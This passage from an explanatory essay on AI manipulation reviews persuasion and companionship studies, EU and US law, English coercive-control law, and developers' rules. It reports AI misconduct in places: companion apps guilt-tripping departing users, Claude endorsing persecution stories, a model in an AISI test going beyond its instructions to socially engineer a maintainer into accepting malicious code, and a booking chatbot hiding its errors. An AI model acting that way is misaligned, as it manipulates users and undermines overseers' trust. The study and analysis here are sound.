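Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed, while those in which it attacked other people or made participants doubt their surroundings were more likely to. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to fear because the person is already resisting. To test whether such appeals reduce success, researchers would have to give two groups the same facts and add a frightening appeal for only one of them.

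Researchers can therefore use this design to learn what the model did, but not why a particular person changed her mind. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of results "persuasive efficacy" because it counts people who found a good argument convincing along with people who gave in to pressure. The design also can't detect the main effect of gaslighting, which is lasting damage to self-trust. To detect that damage, researchers could test a month later how much weight people give to advice on an unrelated topic. If the conversations had damaged their self-trust, their *w*, as used in Mara's sums, would be lower than the comparison group's.

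*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) instead distinguishes beneficial persuasion from potentially harmful manipulation. In its experiment, 233 people faced either financial or emotional decisions, and the researchers concluded that AI can manipulate such choices. But manipulation can also be for a person's own good, as with the flirting nurse or a chatbot that invents a deadline to get someone out of a bad investment.

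The study used real people because simulated users lack the changing beliefs and feelings that make people easier or harder to influence. A talk called *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* gives a related reason for testing on people. An automated check can find a persuasive argument in a chatbot's reply, but the argument's effect depends on who reads it and what they already think.

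### Wanting more of something one enjoys less

A trial of AI companionship comes closer to measuring a want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make some versions warm and others cold, and randomly assigned participants to a version. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in building a relationship.

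Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can keep seeking an experience they enjoy less and less. In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people who talked to warm versions felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended than people who talked to cold ones, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. After four weeks, the researchers found no discernible benefit to mental or social wellbeing.

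Sadness at the end of a conversation is only a rough measure of attachment. It increased for the cold versions too, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily chats. Some people might feel the same about losing any pleasant routine. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports a review of 12 studies which concluded that the evidence is not enough to show true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

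Because the versions were assigned at random, the trial can show that warmth increased the wish for more, but not by itself whether the warmth was manipulative. One user may come back because the conversations are pleasant, and another because she believes the chatbot's stories about its life. Participants with warm versions came to see the chatbot as relatively more like a friend than a tool. Researchers could tell a random half of such users that the stories were invented. If those users lost interest, their wish would have depended on a false belief. If they didn't, it might be no more suspicious than fondness for a character in a novel.

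Companion apps sometimes pressure users more openly. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a GPT model pose as users of these apps, then examined how the apps replied when it said goodbye. Reviewers identified six kinds of manipulative reply. Some suggested that the user was hurting the chatbot by leaving, a guilt trip much like the one Mike used on Janice. Others pressed the user to answer questions before going. Simulated users can't feel guilty, so this method shows how the apps reply but not whether the replies keep people talking against their better judgment. To find that out, researchers have to test the replies on people and ask whether they had wanted to stay.

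### Taking the AI away

Researchers can also test for an influence by removing it, as with the check for a threat. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Of these users, 84.4% used AI mainly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people. They were still less lonely than the one-day group two weeks after they resumed using AI.

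Some participants said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. If so, their earlier habit had reduced their contact with others without anyone deceiving or pressing them, much as habit alone could weaken Mara's interest in nursing. ChatGPT had probably not persuaded them to avoid company either. The experiment measured loneliness and behavior, so it doesn't show whether participants came to *value* company more. But its design would suit a study of goals, because researchers remove the influence and then follow people after it returns.

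### Distorted beliefs and values in real chats

To study conversations that weren't arranged for an experiment, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

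The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, but it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Risks were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle than technical subjects. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it called the user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. Some users had it write romantic messages, which they appeared to send word for word.

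A few users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". Such a remark is evidence that a person doesn't accept an action as her own, which a signature or a belief rating can't provide. But researchers see it only if she comes back and tells the chatbot.

For this reason, the study mostly measures the *potential* for distortion. The researchers could examine only single conversations, so they would miss harm that built up over months. They also couldn't compare users with similar people who had never asked Claude for advice. A person who receives a ready-made decision may have given up her own judgment, or she may have thought about the decision for weeks and wanted help with the wording.

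Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual, much as they had liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risks seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. People may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have started rating conversations.

### Do the results hold outside the laboratory?

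The most common doubt about the persuasion experiments is that researchers paid participants for their attention. Both AISI and the Oxford Internet Institute caution that people may not choose to have long, demanding political conversations. Outside an experiment, they can close the window or ask a friend. Hackenburg and colleagues add that messages vary much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so a weak message that reaches millions may have more effect than a persuasive chatbot that few people use. Their human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so an AI that outperformed them may not outperform someone the participant trusts.

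A 13-point effect in a paid conversation therefore doesn't mean that a campaign could move a whole country by 13 points. The results are still useful, though. Participants who were only being polite to the researchers probably wouldn't have kept even part of their new opinions for months, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week without being paid.

Experiments can understate the danger too. Ethical rules keep the stakes low, so DeepMind's participants chose between fictitious supplements, and the petition study ended with a full explanation. Most experiments also involve one conversation or a few, while someone with a companion app may talk to it every night for a year. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. The experiments probably overstate the influence of a single political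 chat in ordinary life, but they may understate the influence of a chatbot someone trusts and uses every day, as the reports of delusions that grew over long conversations suggest.

Reports of misuse have begun to appear. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions extremist groups that use AI to expand recruitment, and state-linked groups that use it to build false identities and get jobs at Western companies. In one of AISI's own tests, a model trying to solve a security challenge went beyond its instructions and used social engineering to try to get a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code. AISI notes that such examples illustrate risks but don't show how effective the influence is.

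### What would show a lasting change of goal

Goals are harder to measure than opinions, because people's answers depend on what they think is possible. If researchers ask Mara whether she plans to become a nurse, she may say no because she expects to fail. They should also ask whether she would do it if she had a place on a nursing course and knew she would pass. A yes would show that she still has the same final goal.

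The companionship trial tracked a want over several weeks, the study of expert persuaders followed up with people months later, and the conspiracy experiments corrected false beliefs. One study could do all three. Suppose researchers follow people who hope to become nurses and who use an AI careers adviser for three months. The researchers randomly assign half of them an honest adviser and the other half one that exaggerates how often students fail. No ethics committee should approve this study, but it shows what a safer one would need to measure.

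The researchers then take the advisers away and correct the false claims for a random half of each group. Six months later, they ask everyone how much they would want to be a nurse if they could be sure of passing. The averages, on an invented scale from 0 to 100, might look like this:

| Adviser | No correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70 | 72 |
| Misleading | 50 | 67 |

Without a correction, the misleading adviser lowers the wish to be a nurse by 20 points, and the effect lasts for six months after the conversations stop. With a correction, the difference is 5 points. About 15 of the 20 points therefore depend on beliefs that the correction could repair, even though the question told people to assume they would pass. This is consistent with sour grapes, in which people want something less because they think they can't get it.

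The people with the honest adviser should also receive the correction, because encouraging facts may make anyone keener on nursing. Here the facts added 2 points in that group. Without that comparison, the researchers would conclude that the correction undid 17 points of distortion instead of 15. The correction in the conspiracy experiments has the same problem.

The remaining 5 points could come from lost self-trust, lingering dread or new interests. Testing how much weight people give their own judgment would help detect lost self-trust. The researchers should also look at whether people will make sacrifices, such as giving up a Saturday to visit a ward. They could then tell participants exactly how the adviser had influenced them and ask whether they still want the same things.

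## Where laws and developers' rules draw the line

If a European company sells a careers adviser that exaggerates how often nursing students fail, a regulator has to decide whether that is legal, even though philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is. Lawmakers and AI companies mostly handle this by choosing a rough test and limiting it to the cases they most want to stop.

### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

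Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists practices that have been illegal since February 2025. Point (1)(a) concerns manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* split it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
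3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the Commission wants regulators to read the ban narrowly.

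The second condition combines several philosophical tests. Subliminal techniques bypass reason, and deceptive ones are trickery. The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative" techniques, but the European Commission interprets them as techniques that aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. The Commission also uses the hidden-influence test when it contrasts manipulation, which it considers mostly covert, with transparent persuasion. But the Act's explanatory note, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, extends the ban to techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. A companion app's guilt trip could therefore count if a user couldn't resist it. Ordinary guilt trips probably wouldn't, since someone like Janice could still have gone to Brazil.

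The European Commission reads "purposefully" as covering manipulative effects that no human intended, although the word suggests that somebody must intend them. It cites Carroll and colleagues' paper on how systems can pick up manipulative behavior from their training data. The makers of the video app therefore couldn't defend themselves by saying software chose the message. They might have a defense if the manipulation was incidental and they had taken proper precautions. The Commission is similarly lenient about chatbots that make things up by accident, provided the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the chatbot out of sensitive areas such as health and education. This approach is close to Klenk's carelessness test, applied to the designers.

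For the third condition, regulators compare what people decided with what they would have decided without the technique, as one might ask what Mara would have done if she hadn't seen the forged letter. They don't have to prove that anyone's decision changed, only that the system was likely to change it. They normally consider an average member of the group the system affects, but they can look at one person if the manipulation is highly personalized.

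This condition works better for decisions than for goals. The Commission includes damage to people's beliefs and opinions, but the article still requires a decision. A woman whose interest in nursing faded over two years might never have made one. And someone who came to want angry political clips because of her feed may make a well-informed choice every time she opens the app.

The fourth condition covers physical, psychological and financial harm. To judge whether harm is significant, the European Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Lost autonomy isn't on the list of harms, although protecting autonomy is one of the ban's stated purposes. The careers adviser probably meets the first three conditions. To ban it, a regulator would also have to show that users who gave up nursing suffered significant financial or psychological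 harm, which would be difficult if they found other jobs that paid just as well.

### One chatbot that is banned and one that passes

Two examples of health chatbots in the Commission's guidelines show how much its decisions depend on harm. The "impaired decision" entry for the second chatbot is an inference, because the Commission decides that case on harm alone.

| Condition | Well-being chatbot | Stop-smoking chatbot |
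|---|---|---|
| Technique | Exploits users' individual vulnerabilities | Subliminal messages |
| Aim or effect | Meant to promote health, but encourages exercise without rest or water | Meant to steer users away from smoking, and does |
| Impaired decision | Some users follow advice they otherwise wouldn't have | Probably, since users can't weigh messages they don't notice |
| Significant harm | Heart attacks or other serious illness | Temporary discomfort, outweighed by better health |
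| Result | Banned | Passes |

The stop-smoking chatbot is manipulative by almost any philosophical test, since it works like the imaginary cinema advert for Coke. Article 5(1)(a) permits it because it benefits its users, as the nurse's flirting benefited her patient. Anyone who thinks the nurse wronged her patient should conclude that the provision permits some wrongful manipulation.

The European Commission also describes a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques openly, with its users' free and informed consent. The Commission says this system isn't manipulative. That is a better reason for allowing it, because the users have chosen the method as well as the goal.

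EU consumer law covers some of what the Act leaves out. It forbids unfair commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm. The guidelines also cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that even accurate information can mislead consumers if a company presents it in a distorted way, which could cover paltering. But this law protects people's decisions as consumers, so it wouldn't help a woman if a free chatbot talked her into distrusting her sister.

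### Amendments and enforcement

In July 2026 the European Union amended Article 5 to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, but it didn't change point (1)(a). The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The amendments also make the Commission's AI Office the only enforcer for certain systems, including some built on general-purpose models, the kind of model behind most chatbots.

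Enforcement has barely begun. In *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026), the Danish regulator Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced that it had finished its first inspections for banned practices. The case in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerns incidents at AI laboratories, not the manipulation of users. For now, the best guide to Article 5(1)(a) is the European Commission's reading. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that this reading isn't binding and that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative one.

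### Tricking customers and wearing them down

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, sued Amazon in June 2023 over its paid subscription, Prime. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) accused Amazon of using "dark patterns", manipulative designs that trick users into decisions they otherwise wouldn't have made. This definition uses almost the same comparison as the third condition of the European ban.

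Part of the case was about signing up for Prime. According to the FTC, customers often had trouble finding the option to buy without joining, and the button that completed some purchases didn't make clear that it also started a recurring subscription. A customer who thought she was only buying a kettle had a false belief about what she was agreeing to, so this is trickery.

The rest was about cancelling, a process Amazon called "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Courthouse News reports that it took four pages, six clicks and 15 options, compared with one or two clicks to join. Along the way, customers were offered discounts to stay. According to Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*, a button marked "End Membership" led into this process instead of ending the membership. The Dispatch reports that the FTC also objected to "confirmshaming",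 or wording that makes people feel guilty about declining.

The misleading button is trickery too, but most of Amazon's process just makes leaving more tiresome. Someone who gives up on the third page still wants to leave and knows that she hasn't. Her position is a much milder version of Mara's when Tom threatened to keep her wages. In Barnhill's terms, the company has manipulated her situation. As with a threat, the test is to remove what's in the way. If she cancels as soon as someone gives her a one-click button, the obstacles were holding her back.

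Vice cites a report, based on internal documents, that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad. That figure doesn't show how many customers gave up in frustration and how many were glad to accept a discount. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling simpler because those changes hurt profits. If that is true, it is more telling than the 14% figure because it is good evidence of what the leaders cared about, which the carelessness test requires.

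The two sides settled in September 2025, on the second day of the trial. Alston & Bird (2025) report that Amazon agreed to a $1 billion penalty, up to $1.5 billion in compensation for customers, and extensive requirements for how it runs subscriptions. According to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), the company admitted no guilt and said it had always followed the law.

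The FTC didn't need a theory of manipulation for this case because American law already requires companies that sell subscriptions online to state the terms clearly, get informed consent before charging and provide a simple way to cancel. But those duties concern payments, so they don't apply to a free app that uses the same methods to take up people's time.

### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

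Cass Sunstein's 2025 proposal for a legal right not to be manipulated would go further than rules about subscriptions. He defines manipulation roughly as trickery that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberate choice, and he accepts that this definition has unclear boundaries. A law against everything it might cover would threaten ordinary advertising and political campaigning, and people couldn't tell in advance what was illegal.

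He therefore wants lawmakers to begin with particular practices, especially those that take people's money or time without their real agreement, which he compares to theft. For this purpose, a definition only has to identify the clear cases and explain why they belong together. Lawmakers can ban hidden subscription charges without first deciding whether the surgeon who quotes only the survival rate is manipulating her patient.

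This seems right about Amazon's sign-up button, and courts already apply words such as "unfair" and "reasonable" without exact definitions. If a law bans particular practices, designers can invent new ones. A general right would help with those, but it would also bring back the uncertainty that Sunstein wants to avoid. His approach also has gaps, because a definition built on trickery doesn't clearly cover open nagging, and it is hard to put a price on Mara's trust in her own memory.

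### Gaslighting under English law

Rules about companies and customers wouldn't help Mara much against her brother. In England and Wales, section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes controlling or coercive behaviour in close relationships a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years. The main conditions are:

1. The offender repeatedly or continuously behaves in a controlling or coercive way towards the victim.
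2. The two are personally connected, for example as partners, former partners or relatives.
3. The behavior has a serious effect. Either she fears violence on at least two occasions, or she suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts her daily life.
4. He knows, or ought to know, that it will have this effect.

Since 2023 the offence has covered relatives who live apart, so it could apply to Tom wherever he lives. Prosecutors don't have to prove that he meant to undermine Mara if they can show that a reasonable person who knew what he knew would have foreseen the effect. The offence wouldn't cover Mara's aunt, because she made only one remark. Someone who believes he is acting in the other person's best interests and behaves reasonably has a defence, unless he has made her fear violence. That should protect the husband who truthfully points out his wife's memory loss to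 help her.

The serious effect is the hardest condition to prove. Mara isn't afraid of violence. Believing that she is losing her memory may well distress her, and giving up a career is a large disruption. But by August she may be calm, and even grateful to Tom for his patience. She may show less distress the more fully she accepts his account of her, even though the damage is greater.

The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance describes controlling behavior as acts that make someone subordinate or dependent, for example by isolating them from support and depriving them of what they need for independence, resistance and escape. That fits what Tom did to Mara's confidence. Prosecutors can use messages, diaries, bank records and testimony from friends and family as evidence.

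"Controlling" describes Tom's behavior better than "coercive" does. The guidance associates coercive behavior with assaults, threats, humiliation and intimidation. Abramson argues that some gaslighters use threats, but Tom only moved invoices and denied conversations, which doesn't meet Nozick's conditions for coercion. A jury that expects coercion may look for something Mara was afraid to refuse and find nothing. Friends who think Tom coerced her may also assume she will recover as soon as she gets away from him, as she might have if he had only threatened her.

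Putting both words in one offence still has a good practical reason, which is that abusers often combine threats with gaslighting and prosecutors would find it hard to say which had which effect. A more serious gap is that the offence doesn't cover colleagues or fellow students, so the students in Skeptical Peers couldn't commit it.

### The rules AI developers set themselves

AI companies have written rules that cover much more of ordinary conversation than these laws do. But the rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, and training may not produce that behavior. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged flattery when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

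In January 2026 Anthropic published a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. It allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to their emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic also counts it as deception to create a false impression with selective framing or technically true statements.

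This rule is close to Noggle's trickery test. It would allow the picture of a diseased lung and rule out the misleading use of true facts that Costello and colleagues found in their conspiracy experiments. Like Noggle's test, it can let a sincere mistake pass, because Claude has to judge what is accurate and relevant.

Anthropic adds a version of the hidden-influence test as a warning sign. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. This test would catch many tricks, but it might miss those of a model that learned during training to justify them, like the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

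The constitution also covers dependence on Claude, which Anthropic considers acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This standard resembles Frankfurt's and has the same problem, since by August Mara might sincerely endorse letting a chatbot make all her decisions.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec draw the line according to whose purpose the influence serves. They forbid the model to steer users toward its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, by hiding relevant facts or by stressing one side. They treat influence as legitimate when it helps people reach their own conclusions and goals. This fits Renzo's complaint that manipulators impose ends on other people. But a model can mislead someone without having an agenda in any ordinary sense, as the booking chatbot did when it learned to hide errors. OpenAI has to deal with such cases through separate rules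 on honesty and flattery.

The Spec also lets the model write political arguments for a general audience, but not material that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. Tailoring added little persuasive effect in the AI Security Institute's experiments, so a rule against it will probably do little to limit how persuasive a model is. Exploiting someone's particular fears may still be wrong, regardless of how well it works.

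In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches it if its manipulative abilities could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, leading to harm on a severe scale. Reaching the threshold calls for extra safety measures. It isn't meant to define legitimate influence or to guide how a model talks to one user, so a chatbot could gaslight somebody and still be far below it. DeepMind also has to separate manipulation from good argument before it can apply the threshold, but the main measure of results in its own experiments counted both.

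Suppose a gym tells its chatbot to talk members out of cancelling. If the chatbot runs on Claude, Anthropic's rules let it mention a real discount but not invent a deadline, even if the gym orders it to. OpenAI's rule about agendas applies less directly because the agenda is the gym's, so the invented deadline would have to fall under the rules on honesty. DeepMind's threshold does not apply to a single gym. It is harder to say whether any of these rules would stop the chatbot from politely asking a member six times whether she is sure.
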